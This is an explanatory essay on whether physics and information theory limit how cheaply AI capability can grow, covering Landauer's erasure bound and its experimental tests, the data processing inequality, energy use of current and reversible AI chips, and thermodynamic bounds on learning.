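# Physical and information-theoretic limits on how cheaply intelligence can be gained

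## The question and the concepts it needs

Every computer turns electrical energy into heat as it works, and every learner, human or machine, needs observations and assumptions with which to interpret them. Physics and information theory set minimum amounts for some of these inputs. Researchers disagree about what the minimums imply for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the cognitive work people do, and for superintelligence, a system that does such work far better than people. One camp holds that a machine that produced great value from almost no input would break the same sort of law that rules out an engine without fuel. The other accepts the laws but argues that today's machines operate so far above the minimums that there is room for very large gains from very little input.

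Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, made the case for the first camp in a November 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*. He imagines 1925, with cars changing society, the stock market soaring, and every major manufacturer spending heavily to be first with a car that needs no fuel. He wonders whether the billions that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, is putting into superintelligence are a similar bet. Perpetual motion is ruled out by the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Lawrence would like an equivalent law for intelligence, and he starts from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to create a usable temperature difference without doing any work. One resolution of the paradox uses Landauer's bound, the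 minimum heat that erasing a bit of memory must release. The demon must eventually erase its records, which releases at least that much heat for each bit.

The comparison is narrower than it first looks. Lawrence says in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the equivalent of perpetual motion is a "superintelligence singularity", which usually means a machine that improves itself, uses each improvement to improve itself faster, and never stops. That doesn't cover a machine that is merely much cleverer than people and has a large power station to run it. In the post's last paragraph, however, he drops this distinction and calls the promise of superintelligence as silly as that of perpetual motion. He also expects AI to change the world as much as the car did, and admits that his formal work is "still a long way from its destination". *Information and Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2026), the slides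 for an October talk, puts the comparison as a question: "Same fundamental impossibility?"

The other camp agrees with him about the endless version. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, dismisses infinite progress as implausible and then tries to measure how much finite progress is left. It measures this in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computation. The note estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and better chips about 6. The software figure starts from a guess that a human lifetime of learning takes $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and that GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The note then adds the midpoint of a further four to ten orders for better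 data and for algorithms better than the brain's. So about seven of the twelve orders rest on a judgement about how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. The note also says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit.

### Three claims

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Intelligence has a minimum cost in energy, data or some other input.
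2. Present systems are already near that minimum.
3. The gains still to come must therefore be small.

Few dispute that any machine that erases memory must use some minimum amount of energy. How close present systems are to the minimum has to be measured, and can differ from one input to another. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a system near the minimum must stop growing. A system already at the minimum for each operation can still grow if its owners buy more operations, and a system far above it can stall because improvements have become too hard to find.

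Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for methods that run language models at low numerical precision, makes all three claims in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He starts with data movement. As transistors shrink, arithmetic requires fewer resources, but fetching numbers from memory requires relatively more, and memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He says GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from one-off features, such as arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number, and he thinks these have run out. He expects scaling to last one or two more years. He argues that "linear progress needs exponential resources" in every field, and concludes that even a superintelligence would fill gaps in capability without setting off runaway progress.

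The limit Dettmers describes applies to chips that move numbers back and forth between memory and arithmetic units. The thermodynamic minimum is much further off, about six orders of magnitude away on Forethought's estimate, so Dettmers and Forethought could both be right about the limits they describe. In an earlier comment, quoted in the LessWrong thread *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, Dettmers predicted that computing would reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years", with two further orders of magnitude of capability still realistic.

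Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied to this kind of argument a week after Dettmers's essay. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running a trained model often uses less than 10%. Fu adds that current models were trained on older hardware, so their results don't yet reflect the newest chips. Together AI sells computing for AI and has a stake in the answer. Even if these figures are right, perfect use of the chips would speed up training fivefold, which is less than one order of magnitude. That is enough to cast doubt on a forecast of one or two more years of scaling, but it adds very little support for an estimate of eighteen orders of magnitude.

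### What can run short, and what the output is worth

The inputs that matter here are energy, computation, data and prior assumptions (what a learner takes for granted before it sees any data). They have different units and different limits, and to some degree they can replace one another. A learner with good assumptions needs less data, and more computation can often extract more from the same data. A shortage of one input is therefore only weak evidence that progress will stop altogether.

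Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence and fear it, rely on this in *But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*. Their answer is "probably not", and their main evidence is humans, who learn from far less data than language models do and whose bodies run on about 100 watts. So no law of nature rules out general intelligence at that level of power consumption. This is very strong evidence that present systems are not near the minimum. It is much less useful for predicting when more efficient systems will arrive, since knowing that something is possible does not tell engineers how to build it or what resources the search will require. Counting only a child's own data also leaves out what the child inherits from evolution.

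An engine takes in energy and gives out energy, so conservation of energy limits its output to its input. No similar law connects the joules or bits that go into a decision with the value of the result, in money or lives. Learning whether a drug is poisonous can save lives, yet it takes one bit, the same as learning whether a coin landed heads.

### One card among 32

A small game is enough to define the terms. A dealer draws one card at random from a pack of 32, with eight ranks in each of four suits, and a player has to identify it with yes-or-no questions. "Is it red?" leaves 16 candidates whatever the answer. Four more questions that each halve the candidates leave 8, then 4, then 2, then 1. Five questions always suffice, and no other scheme needs fewer on average. Each answer tells the player which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and that amount of information is one *bit*.

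The *entropy* of the card is the average number of bits needed to say which card it is. If $p(x)$ is the probability of card $x$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

which for 32 equally likely cards comes to $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. Now let the dealer cheat and produce the ace of spades half the time, and otherwise one of the other 31 cards at random. The entropy falls to about 3.5 bits. A player who knows about the trick asks for the ace of spades first, finishes after one question in half the games, and averages about 3.5 questions. (Entropy in physics is the same quantity in other units: one bit is $k_B \ln 2$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. This conversion is what lets anyone put a price in heat on a bit at all.)

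The *prior* is what the player believes before the first question, here a weight on each card. Against the cheat, a player with the right prior needs about one and a half fewer questions per game than a player who treats all the cards alike. Against an honest dealer, the same prior raises the average to about 5.8 questions, because the first question is nearly always wasted. A prior helps only where it fits the world, and the no free lunch theorems generalize this point. In machine learning, the prior may be an explicit weighting of hypotheses, as it is here, or it may be built into the structure of the learner, where people often call it inductive bias.

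Go back to the honest dealer and give the player a friend who glimpses the card and reports its suit. Eight candidates remain, so the player's uncertainty drops from five bits to three. The *mutual information* between the card $X$ and the report $Y$ is the size of that drop, averaged over all the reports the friend might make:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = 5 - 3 = 2 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy left once the player has heard the report. A friend who never looked and named a suit at random would supply zero bits, however confident the tone.

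### Why processing adds no information

Suppose the friend writes "hearts" on a slip of paper and leaves, and the player feeds the slip to a supercomputer. The computer's input is the same for all eight hearts, so whatever program it runs and whatever random numbers it uses, its output has the same probabilities whether the dealer drew the seven or the king. The output therefore gives no information about which heart was drawn. At best it contains the two bits on the slip, and a program that prints only "red" loses one of them.

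This is the *data processing inequality*. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, which mathematicians write as $X \to Y \to Z$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

"No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference" is the gloss in the lecture notes of Yao Xie. The proof takes one line. There are two ways of splitting up what the slip and the printout together tell the player about the card, and they must agree:

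$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z).$$

The second term on the left is what the printout adds for someone who has already read the slip. It is zero because the slip was the computer's only input. The last term on the right is what the slip adds for someone who has read the printout. It cannot be negative, so $I(X;Y)$ is at least as large as $I(X;Z)$.

This theorem applies only to a single chain with a single source, so a second glimpse of the card starts a new chain. Inside knowledge of a cheating dealer is also an extra input, which enters through the prior. The theorem also measures only information, not the computation needed to extract it. The product of two large prime numbers already determines both primes, so a computer that finds them adds zero bits. Yet nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography depends on that. "Nothing comes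 from nothing" is therefore true of facts about the outside world for which a machine has never had any evidence, but not of everything that thinking can achieve with the evidence already there.

### The inaccessible game

Lawrence (2025) tries a different, formal approach to impossibility in *The Inaccessible Game*, which sets up a system of variables that no outside observer can look into and derives how it must change over time. He borrows three axioms about information loss from the mathematicians John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster: losses in successive steps add up, a coin flip between two processes loses the average of what each would lose, and a slight change to a process changes the loss only slightly. Only the drop in entropy, up to a constant factor, satisfies all three. Lawrence adds a fourth axiom, isolation. From it, with some further requirements, he derives a conservation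 law that the sum of the variables' individual entropies $h_i$ never changes.

If two coins are tied together so that they always land alike, each has one bit of entropy and their individual entropies sum to two bits, but their joint entropy is only one bit because either coin determines the other. If the coins are untied, the sum is still two bits and the joint entropy rises to two. Lawrence calls the sum minus the joint entropy $H$ the multi-information, $I$, so conserving the sum keeps $I + H$ constant. For two variables, $I$ is the mutual information. He then postulates that the system moves towards higher joint entropy as fast as the conservation law permits, which for the coins means from tied towards untied.

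Lawrence recovers Landauer's bound from these rules. Resetting a memory cell removes one bit of entropy from it, so the other variables must take up that bit, and an irreversible reset must also raise the joint entropy. To convert bits into joules, he needs his conserved sum to behave like energy. He argues that it does in very large systems, under certain conditions on how the variables correlate, and checks this numerically on a standard model of a magnet.

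Lawrence acknowledges that he assumes a particular family of probability distributions without having shown that the axioms require it. He also acknowledges that the rules suggest the game begins with a joint entropy of zero, which ordinary entropy does not permit. The tied coins, for example, cannot have less than one bit of entropy as a pair while each has one bit of its own. *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (2026) addresses this problem by using matrices in place of ordinary probability distributions. In his October slides, Lawrence says that everything else he has done collapses if the conservation law is flawed.

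The larger gap is between this work and superintelligence. The 2025 paper contains no definition of intelligence and no theorem about it, and its worked examples are a system of three interacting binary variables, a magnet, and a mass on a spring. A proof that a self-improving machine resembles perpetual motion would need a quantity that measures capability and a law that limits that quantity based on the machine's inputs. Until someone supplies both, the only result forecasters can use from the game is Landauer's bound, which physicists have had since 1961.

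## The minimum energy of erasing a bit, and what a modern chip uses

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum heat of erasure in 1961. The easiest memory cell to derive it from is a box that holds a single gas particle, with a thin partition down the middle. The cell stores a 0 if the particle is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. The box stands in a room at temperature $T$, and nobody knows which side the particle is on. To erase the bit is to follow a procedure that leaves the particle on the left wherever it started:

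1. Pull out the partition, so that the particle wanders through the whole volume $V$. This takes no work.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until it reaches the middle. The particle keeps bouncing off the piston. By the gas law for one particle, it pushes back with an average pressure of $k_B T / v$ when the space left to it is $v$.
3. Put the partition back and take the piston away.

All the work is in the second step:

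$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{k_B T}{v}\, dv = k_B T \ln 2.$$

The average energy of a gas particle depends only on temperature, which the room holds constant. The particle therefore ends with the same average energy, and the work passes into the room as heat. At 300 kelvin, this heat is $1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693$, or about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

The second law shows that no other procedure can erase the bit with less energy than this one. The reset takes the cell from two equally likely states to one, so its entropy falls from $k_B \ln 2$ to zero. The room's entropy must rise by at least as much. A room at temperature $T$ that absorbs heat $Q$ gains entropy $Q/T$, so $Q \ge k_B T \ln 2$. The argument doesn't depend on particles or pistons, so it also applies to a transistor or a patch of magnetic tape.

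### The first direct test

The first direct test of the bound was published in 2012, about fifty years after the bound was proposed. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015), written by three members of the team, describes the experiment in full. The memory cell was a silica bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second created two traps about a micrometre apart, the left for 0 and the right for 1. At high laser power, the barrier between the traps was more than $8\,k_B T$, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop across by chance.

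To erase the bit, the team lowered the laser power until the barrier was only about $2.2\,k_B T$. They slid the cell of water sideways, faster and faster, so that the water dragged the bead towards the left trap. They then stopped the cell and raised the barrier. They made the same movements whether the bead started on the left or the right, and counted both cases equally. A camera followed the bead, and the team calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's motion, averaging over a few hundred runs at each setting.

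Faster erasure released more heat. The fitted curve falls from about $2.3\,k_B T$ for a five-second pull to about $1.0\,k_B T$ for a thirty-second pull. The error on each point was about $0.15\,k_B T$. When the team left the limit for an infinitely slow pull as a free parameter, the fit gave $0.72\,k_B T$, compared with the theoretical $0.693\,k_B T$. This bound applies only to the average heat over many runs. Some single runs released less, and a few absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water happened to push the bead in the right direction.

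The test had two weaknesses. The bead sometimes ended in the wrong trap, and the team excluded those runs from its main figure. The team also didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which they estimated from simulations at about a tenth of the bound. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) notes that the first test involved only partial erasure, and describes a second test that used a different kind of trap. According to a review, *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020), the average heat settled at the bound in both experiments.

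### Why only erasure has this cost

*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains that information processing must dissipate energy only in steps that merge different states into one. Many physicists, including John von Neumann, had mistakenly believed that every elementary step, whether a measurement, a copy or a logical operation, requires roughly $k_B T$ of energy. An AND gate merges states because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the input can't be recovered from a 0. Copying a number onto blank memory merges nothing, since subtracting the original from the copy makes the memory blank again.

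Some experimental evidence supports this. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews a test in which researchers moved electric charge gradually through a resistor. When the transfer erased no information, it dissipated much less than $k_B T \ln 2$. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) still argues against Bennett's view. The resistor result favours his view, but the experiment moved a charge rather than measuring a molecule.

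If merging is the only problem, a computer can avoid it. In Bennett's method for *reversible computation*, the computer runs a program forwards while saving everything it would normally overwrite, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the program backwards until the saved history is gone. Only the input and the answer remain. Any deterministic program can work this way as long as it keeps its input.

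The plain version of the recipe takes about twice as many steps, plus enough memory for the whole history. A later scheme of Bennett's saves only occasional checkpoints and clears them with further backward runs, so it needs far less memory but more steps. Storing the answer also uses up blank memory, which took energy to clear. Whether to count that memory depends on the *accounting boundary*, the stated line around a system that determines which energy and blank memory count as used by it.

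The larger drawback is speed, because the energy lost in a reversible step approaches zero only as the step's speed approaches zero. Charging a wire of capacitance $C$ abruptly to voltage $V$ wastes $\tfrac12 CV^2$. Raising the voltage gradually over a time $t$ wastes only about $(RC/t)\,CV^2$, where $R$ is the resistance, provided $t$ is much longer than $RC$. Doubling $t$ halves the loss, but the chip then needs twice the circuit area to do the same work in the same time.

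Nobody knows how far engineers can improve this trade-off. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a specialist in reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, said he knew of no fundamental limit, but that one may exist. He thought the transition to reversible computing could take decades. He estimated total spending on the field at tens of millions of dollars, compared with trillions on ordinary computing, so slow progress is weak evidence that the idea can't work.

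### One operation on a current chip

The Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, is a fair example of present hardware. NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs, which can perform $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers. The whole site therefore uses about $7 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the power of each Rubin at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which gives 5 to $7 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per FLOP for the chip alone.

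Both results assume that the chip runs at its peak rate and draws its full rated power. Real workloads often reach only a fraction of the peak, which raises the energy per useful FLOP. A chip can also draw less than its rated power. OpenAI rates its Jalapeño chip at 700 watts but measured no more than 550 in sustained use.

Seventy femtojoules is about 25 million times Landauer's bound. That ratio is misleading, though, because it compares a FLOP with the erasure of one bit, and a FLOP generally destroys more than one. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, use a general form of the bound that covers any computation which discards its input:

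$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2 \times \left[ H(\text{input}) - H(\text{output}) \right].$$

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. With 4-bit numbers, the two factors bring in up to eight bits and the new total replaces the old one, so the step loses about eight bits. Engineers count the step as two FLOP, so each FLOP loses about four bits. Rubin's energy use per FLOP is about six million times the minimum for erasing four bits.

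In between, a real circuit also forms partial products and carries, holds each briefly and overwrites it. D'Ambrosia and colleagues point out that resetting these intermediate values takes extra energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that each FLOP takes 30 to 3,000 switches. They start from a 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, and then allow for control circuits and other overheads. If each switch erases one bit, Rubin's energy use is between 8,000 and 800,000 times the bound, with a geometric midpoint of about 80,000.

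Better devices could save a factor of 80,000 with the same kind of circuit. The factor of six million, close to Forethought's estimate of six orders of magnitude, also assumes a circuit that wastes no intermediate bits. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a far larger gap, $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$, because it compares the energy for a whole token (a word or part of a word) with the limit, and counts the roughly $10^{12}$ FLOP behind the token as part of the inefficiency. Better chips could not close that gap without a way to choose the next word using almost no computation.

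### Where the energy goes

Most of the excess comes from moving numbers around. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, list energy costs for chips of the 7-nanometre generation, a few years older than Rubin:

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 7 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 210 |
| Read 64 bits from a small memory on the chip | 7,500 |
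| Read 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory beside the chip | 350,000 |

Sixty-four bits hold four 16-bit numbers, so fetching one of them from the memory beside the chip takes about 400 times as much energy as multiplying it. These fetches are the largest energy use in the table, at about two billion times Landauer's bound per bit. Bennett argued that copying a bit onto blank memory has no minimum energy, so in principle a fetch could use almost none.

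Chip designers reduce the energy used to move data by reusing each number many times once it arrives. Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes a second from its memory, or about $3.8 \times 10^{13}$ 4-bit numbers. To reach its peak rate, it has to perform about 900 FLOP for every number it reads. Training can often come closer to this ratio than answering a single user, which may require reading all the model's weights to produce one token.

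Short wires inside the chip waste energy too. According to Ho and colleagues, wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which hardly changes as transistors shrink. They estimate that an H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip when they wrote, has about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches. Charging and discharging that much wire at 0.7 volts takes about $2.4 \times 10^{-17}$ joules per switch, or some 8,000 times the bound.

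The energy depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy by a factor of twelve. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts. But as the voltage falls, transistors that are off leak a larger fraction of the current they carry when on, and below about 0.2 volts this leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Other work that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

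Part of the excess also pays for reliability. A barrier of $k_B T \ln 2$ would hardly hold a bit at all. The Lyon bead hopped across a barrier three times as high every ten seconds or so, and a chip with billions of transistors can't tolerate anything like that. Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times the bound per switch for this reason. (They print the bound as $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, which is $k_B T$ without the $\ln 2$, but their ranges are so wide that the slip hardly matters.)

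### How much room conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues used these figures to forecast the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. They gave each quantity a range, drew values at random from the ranges, and calculated the maximum efficiency for each draw. Their central estimate was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of five either way. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so the equivalent limit for 16-bit FLOP is $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ per joule. This was 207 times the efficiency of the H100, and they gave even odds that progress would stop at or before that level.

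The specifications of later chips allow a first check. The H100's 16-bit figure comes from Ho and colleagues. Wccftech lists the H100's 8-bit rate and the rates and maximum power of Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA's 2025 chip. Rubin's rates come from NVIDIA, and its power is the higher estimate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

| Chip | Power (watts) | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit FLOP per joule | 4-bit FLOP per joule |
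|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹² | – |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 | – | 3.6 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ |

Over the four years between the H100 and Rubin, efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.2 at 16 bits and 2.7 at 8 bits. The long-run trend that Ho and colleagues cite, a doubling every 2.7 years, would have given about 2.8. Much of the practical gain has come from switching to shorter numbers, which fits Dettmers's view of recent progress. Rubin is still about 170 times below the ceiling at 16 bits and about 310 times below it at 4 bits. The 4-bit gap exceeds 207 because Rubin's 4-bit rate is about nine times its 16-bit rate, while the square rule predicts sixteen. The forecast has not been contradicted, but it has hardly been tested, since chips would need about 21 years at the long-run pace to gain a factor of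 207.

Even a 207-fold gain would cut the electricity cost of a training run of $10^{29}$ FLOP, Forethought's guess for GPT-6, from about $2 billion at the H100's peak efficiency to about $10 million at the 16-bit ceiling, assuming ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But the ceiling covers little more than two of the six orders of magnitude that Forethought expects from better chips. The rest would have to come from hardware that Ho and colleagues leave out, such as reversible logic, analog circuits, optical links, or memory that does its own arithmetic.

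### Reversible and thermodynamic chips

The London startup Vaire has built a reversible test chip called Ice River. A resonator on the chip raises and lowers the voltage smoothly, so much of the energy flows back out of the circuit and can be reused in the next operation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz, where anything above 1 counts as a net gain. If the factor compares the energy used without recovery to the energy used with it, the adder used 29% less, which agrees with the saving of around 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*.

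These are Vaire's own results. When the company said in May 2025 that its technology could halve the electricity for many computations, Kahn (2025) noted in *Fortune* that nobody had independently verified the tests. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic on this first chip simple and unoptimized, and that the second would aim for competitive performance, power and area. A 29% saving is about 0.15 orders of magnitude. It is good evidence that a circuit can recycle energy with the power supply on the same chip, but it shows almost nothing about how close such circuits can get to Landauer's bound, or whether they can go below it.

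Cost is also an obstacle to reversible computing. Ho and colleagues put the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Suppose a reversible version ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation. A buyer would need ten chips to do the same work as one H100, and would save $2,700 on electricity. Ho and colleagues describe the cost of manufacturing a chip as comparable to the cost of its power, so even at manufacturing cost the nine extra chips would cost about ten times the saving. Reversible chips make more sense for an owner who can't get more electricity at any price.

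Thermodynamic chips use thermal noise as a source of random numbers, whereas ordinary chips spend energy keeping it out of their calculations. This suits programs that draw random samples, including some that generate images. The bound still applies to any bit a thermodynamic chip erases.

Extropic, an American startup, has shipped dozens of desktop systems built around its first chip, X0. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announces a much larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 "pbits", circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds. The company says Z1 will use under one watt, sample at over 50 megahertz, and be up to 10,000 times as energy efficient as GPUs "for the right workloads". These figures are specifications rather than measurements, since the company has sent the design for manufacture and plans early access in 2027.

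The specifications allow a rough check of that claim. If every pbit takes a new value 50 million times a second, a chip drawing one watt would use about $7 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per random bit, nearly the same as Rubin uses for one 4-bit FLOP. Each new value depends on sixteen neighbours, so a GPU would need perhaps a few dozen FLOP and a random number to reproduce it. The advantage would then be closer to a factor of fifty than 10,000. It could reach 10,000 only if the chip drew well below one watt or GPUs ran far below their peak on this kind of work.

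Normal Computing, another startup, has a working chip but has published less about its energy use. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), by ARIA, the British research agency that funds the project, reports that the chip, CN101, produced data in its first test in August 2025, but gives no energy measurement. According to ARIA, the company's roadmap targets a thousandfold gain in efficiency, but it is unclear how far the approach can scale or whether it will work across different models. Normal Computing plans a chip for high-resolution image generation in 2026 and one for video in late 2027 or early 2028.

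## The energy a language model uses for each bit it learns

Landauer's bound applies to erasing a bit, whereas a language model learns by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word it predicts next. Physicists have derived a separate minimum energy for learning, which depends on whether the learner has to reuse its memory.

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, start with about the simplest learner possible, a neuron with one weight that has to learn one yes-or-no label. The weight behaves like a particle in a bowl, jostled by heat. Learning pushes it to one side for "yes" and to the other for "no", and the neuron's guess depends on where the weight ends up. In bits, they prove that

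$$I(\text{label};\text{guess}) \le \frac{\Delta S + Q/T}{k_B \ln 2},$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the weight's physical entropy and $Q$ is the heat it releases. The guess can therefore contain no more information about the label than the total entropy that learning produces.

The weight releases less heat when the push builds up more slowly. If the push grows steadily to a final strength $\nu$ over $\tau$ settling times of the weight, the heat released is $\nu^2(e^{-\tau}+\tau-1)/\tau^2$ in units of $k_B T$. A strength of 4 separates the two sides almost completely. At that strength, the weight releases $8\,k_B T$ if the push is applied suddenly, but only $0.16\,k_B T$ if it builds up over 100 settling times. The heat approaches zero as the push becomes infinitely slow.

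The weight can still learn the label without releasing heat because its entropy rises. It started near the middle of the bowl and is now on the left or the right, so someone who doesn't know the label needs one more bit to say where it is. For the neuron to learn something else, the weight's entropy must come back down by one bit. This releases at least Landauer's minimum heat unless a copy of the label is available to reverse the push.

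Goldt and Seifert extend the bound to any number of weights and examples. They also calculate how close learning comes to the bound under a standard biological rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. With many weights, the rule never reaches the bound, even when it releases no heat, because it uses the information in the examples imperfectly. The proof covers rules in which the update to each weight does not depend on the other weights or on the neuron's guesses. Training adjusts a language model's weights using the errors in its predictions, which depend on all the weights, so the proof does not directly cover language models.

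### Remembering things that don't help

A learner can also waste energy by retaining the wrong information. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a physical system pushed around by a changing signal, such as a molecule in a cell. Its memory, $I_{\text{mem}}$, is the mutual information between its state and the signal's present value. Its predictive power, $I_{\text{pred}}$, is the mutual information between the same state and the signal's next value. When the signal changes, the system wastes an average of

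$$W_{\text{diss}} = k_B T \ln 2 \,\left(I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}\right).$$

They call the difference in brackets "nostalgia". Suppose the signal is either up or down and the system tracks it perfectly, so its memory holds one bit. If the signal is a coin toss each time, the memory contains no information about the next value and the system wastes the full $k_B T \ln 2$ at every step. If the signal repeats its last value nine times out of ten, the memory contains 0.53 bits about the next value and the waste falls by about half.

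The equation holds only if the system has no influence on the signal, and it counts information as useful only if it helps predict the next step. Still and colleagues also add up the waste over a whole sequence to get a minimum for the total. This assumes that the system loses free energy as it settles after each change, as *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) states explicitly. For a language model, the amounts are tiny, since a trillion bits of nostalgia would waste only about three billionths of a joule.

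### Bits per joule, and who pays for blank memory

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, turn the learning inequality into a measure of efficiency. They count the bits a learner's memory gains about the hidden structure behind its data (a version of what they call epiplexity) and divide by the energy used. In the card game, the hidden structure would be the dealer's method of cheating, and the data would be the cards he deals. By the data processing inequality, a player's memory can't contain more information about the method than about the cards.

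If the learner keeps reusing the same memory, its entropy can't rise forever, so $\Delta S$ averages to zero. The learner must then release at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat for each bit it learns. At 300 kelvin, it can learn at most $1/(k_B T \ln 2)$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$, bits per joule.

This maximum on bits per joule disappears if the learner starts with blank memory and the energy used to blank it isn't counted. Takahashi and Hayashi prove this with a register of $n$ bits, all set to 0, and a source of $n$ bits to learn from. Copying the source into the blank register is reversible, so a machine that runs slowly enough can do it while releasing arbitrarily little heat. The learner therefore gains up to $n$ bits for almost no energy.

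The missing energy went into blanking the register, and the limit holds again once the accounting includes the supplier of the memory. Blank memory is in effect a fuel, but a weak one. *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?* (2016) puts the energy value of a terabyte at $24 \times 10^{-9}$ joules. An AI company could leave blank memory out of its accounts without noticeably changing its bits per joule. Leaving out cooling, or power lost before it reaches the chips, would matter far more, and Takahashi and Hayashi ask anyone who reports bits per joule to state whether the figure includes them. They also ask for bits per second, because a machine can reach very high bits per joule by running too slowly to be useful.

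### The Pythia example

Nobody can list the hidden structure behind ordinary text, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest using the number of bits a language model saves when compressing text as a rough measure of what it has learned. A model that predicts text well can compress it into fewer bits. Their example uses two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training), both trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

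| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per token on the test | 3.44 | 2.98 |
| Estimated training energy (joules) | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 7.3 × 10⁹ |

The training energies are estimates based on a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per training token and an assumed efficiency of $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per joule. The larger model saves about 0.45 bits per token, or $4.5 \times 10^8$ bits over $10^9$ tokens, and training it takes an extra $4.4 \times 10^9$ joules. That is about 0.1 bits saved per extra joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the limit for reused memory.

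That distance depends on the length chosen for the stream, so it isn't a physical constant. The same two models would score 0.0001 bits per joule with a million tokens and about 30 with 300 billion, although the training energy is the same in each case. Takahashi and Hayashi themselves call the figure "convention-dependent". The test they use, LAMBADA, measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, so the savings may not carry over to running text.

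The underlying problem is that measuring by compression counts a piece of knowledge every time the model uses it, while the thermodynamic limit counts it once, when the model stores it. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger Pythia model can store at most $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ bits. On a stream of more than about 36 billion tokens, the number of bits it saves over the smaller model would exceed the number it can store.

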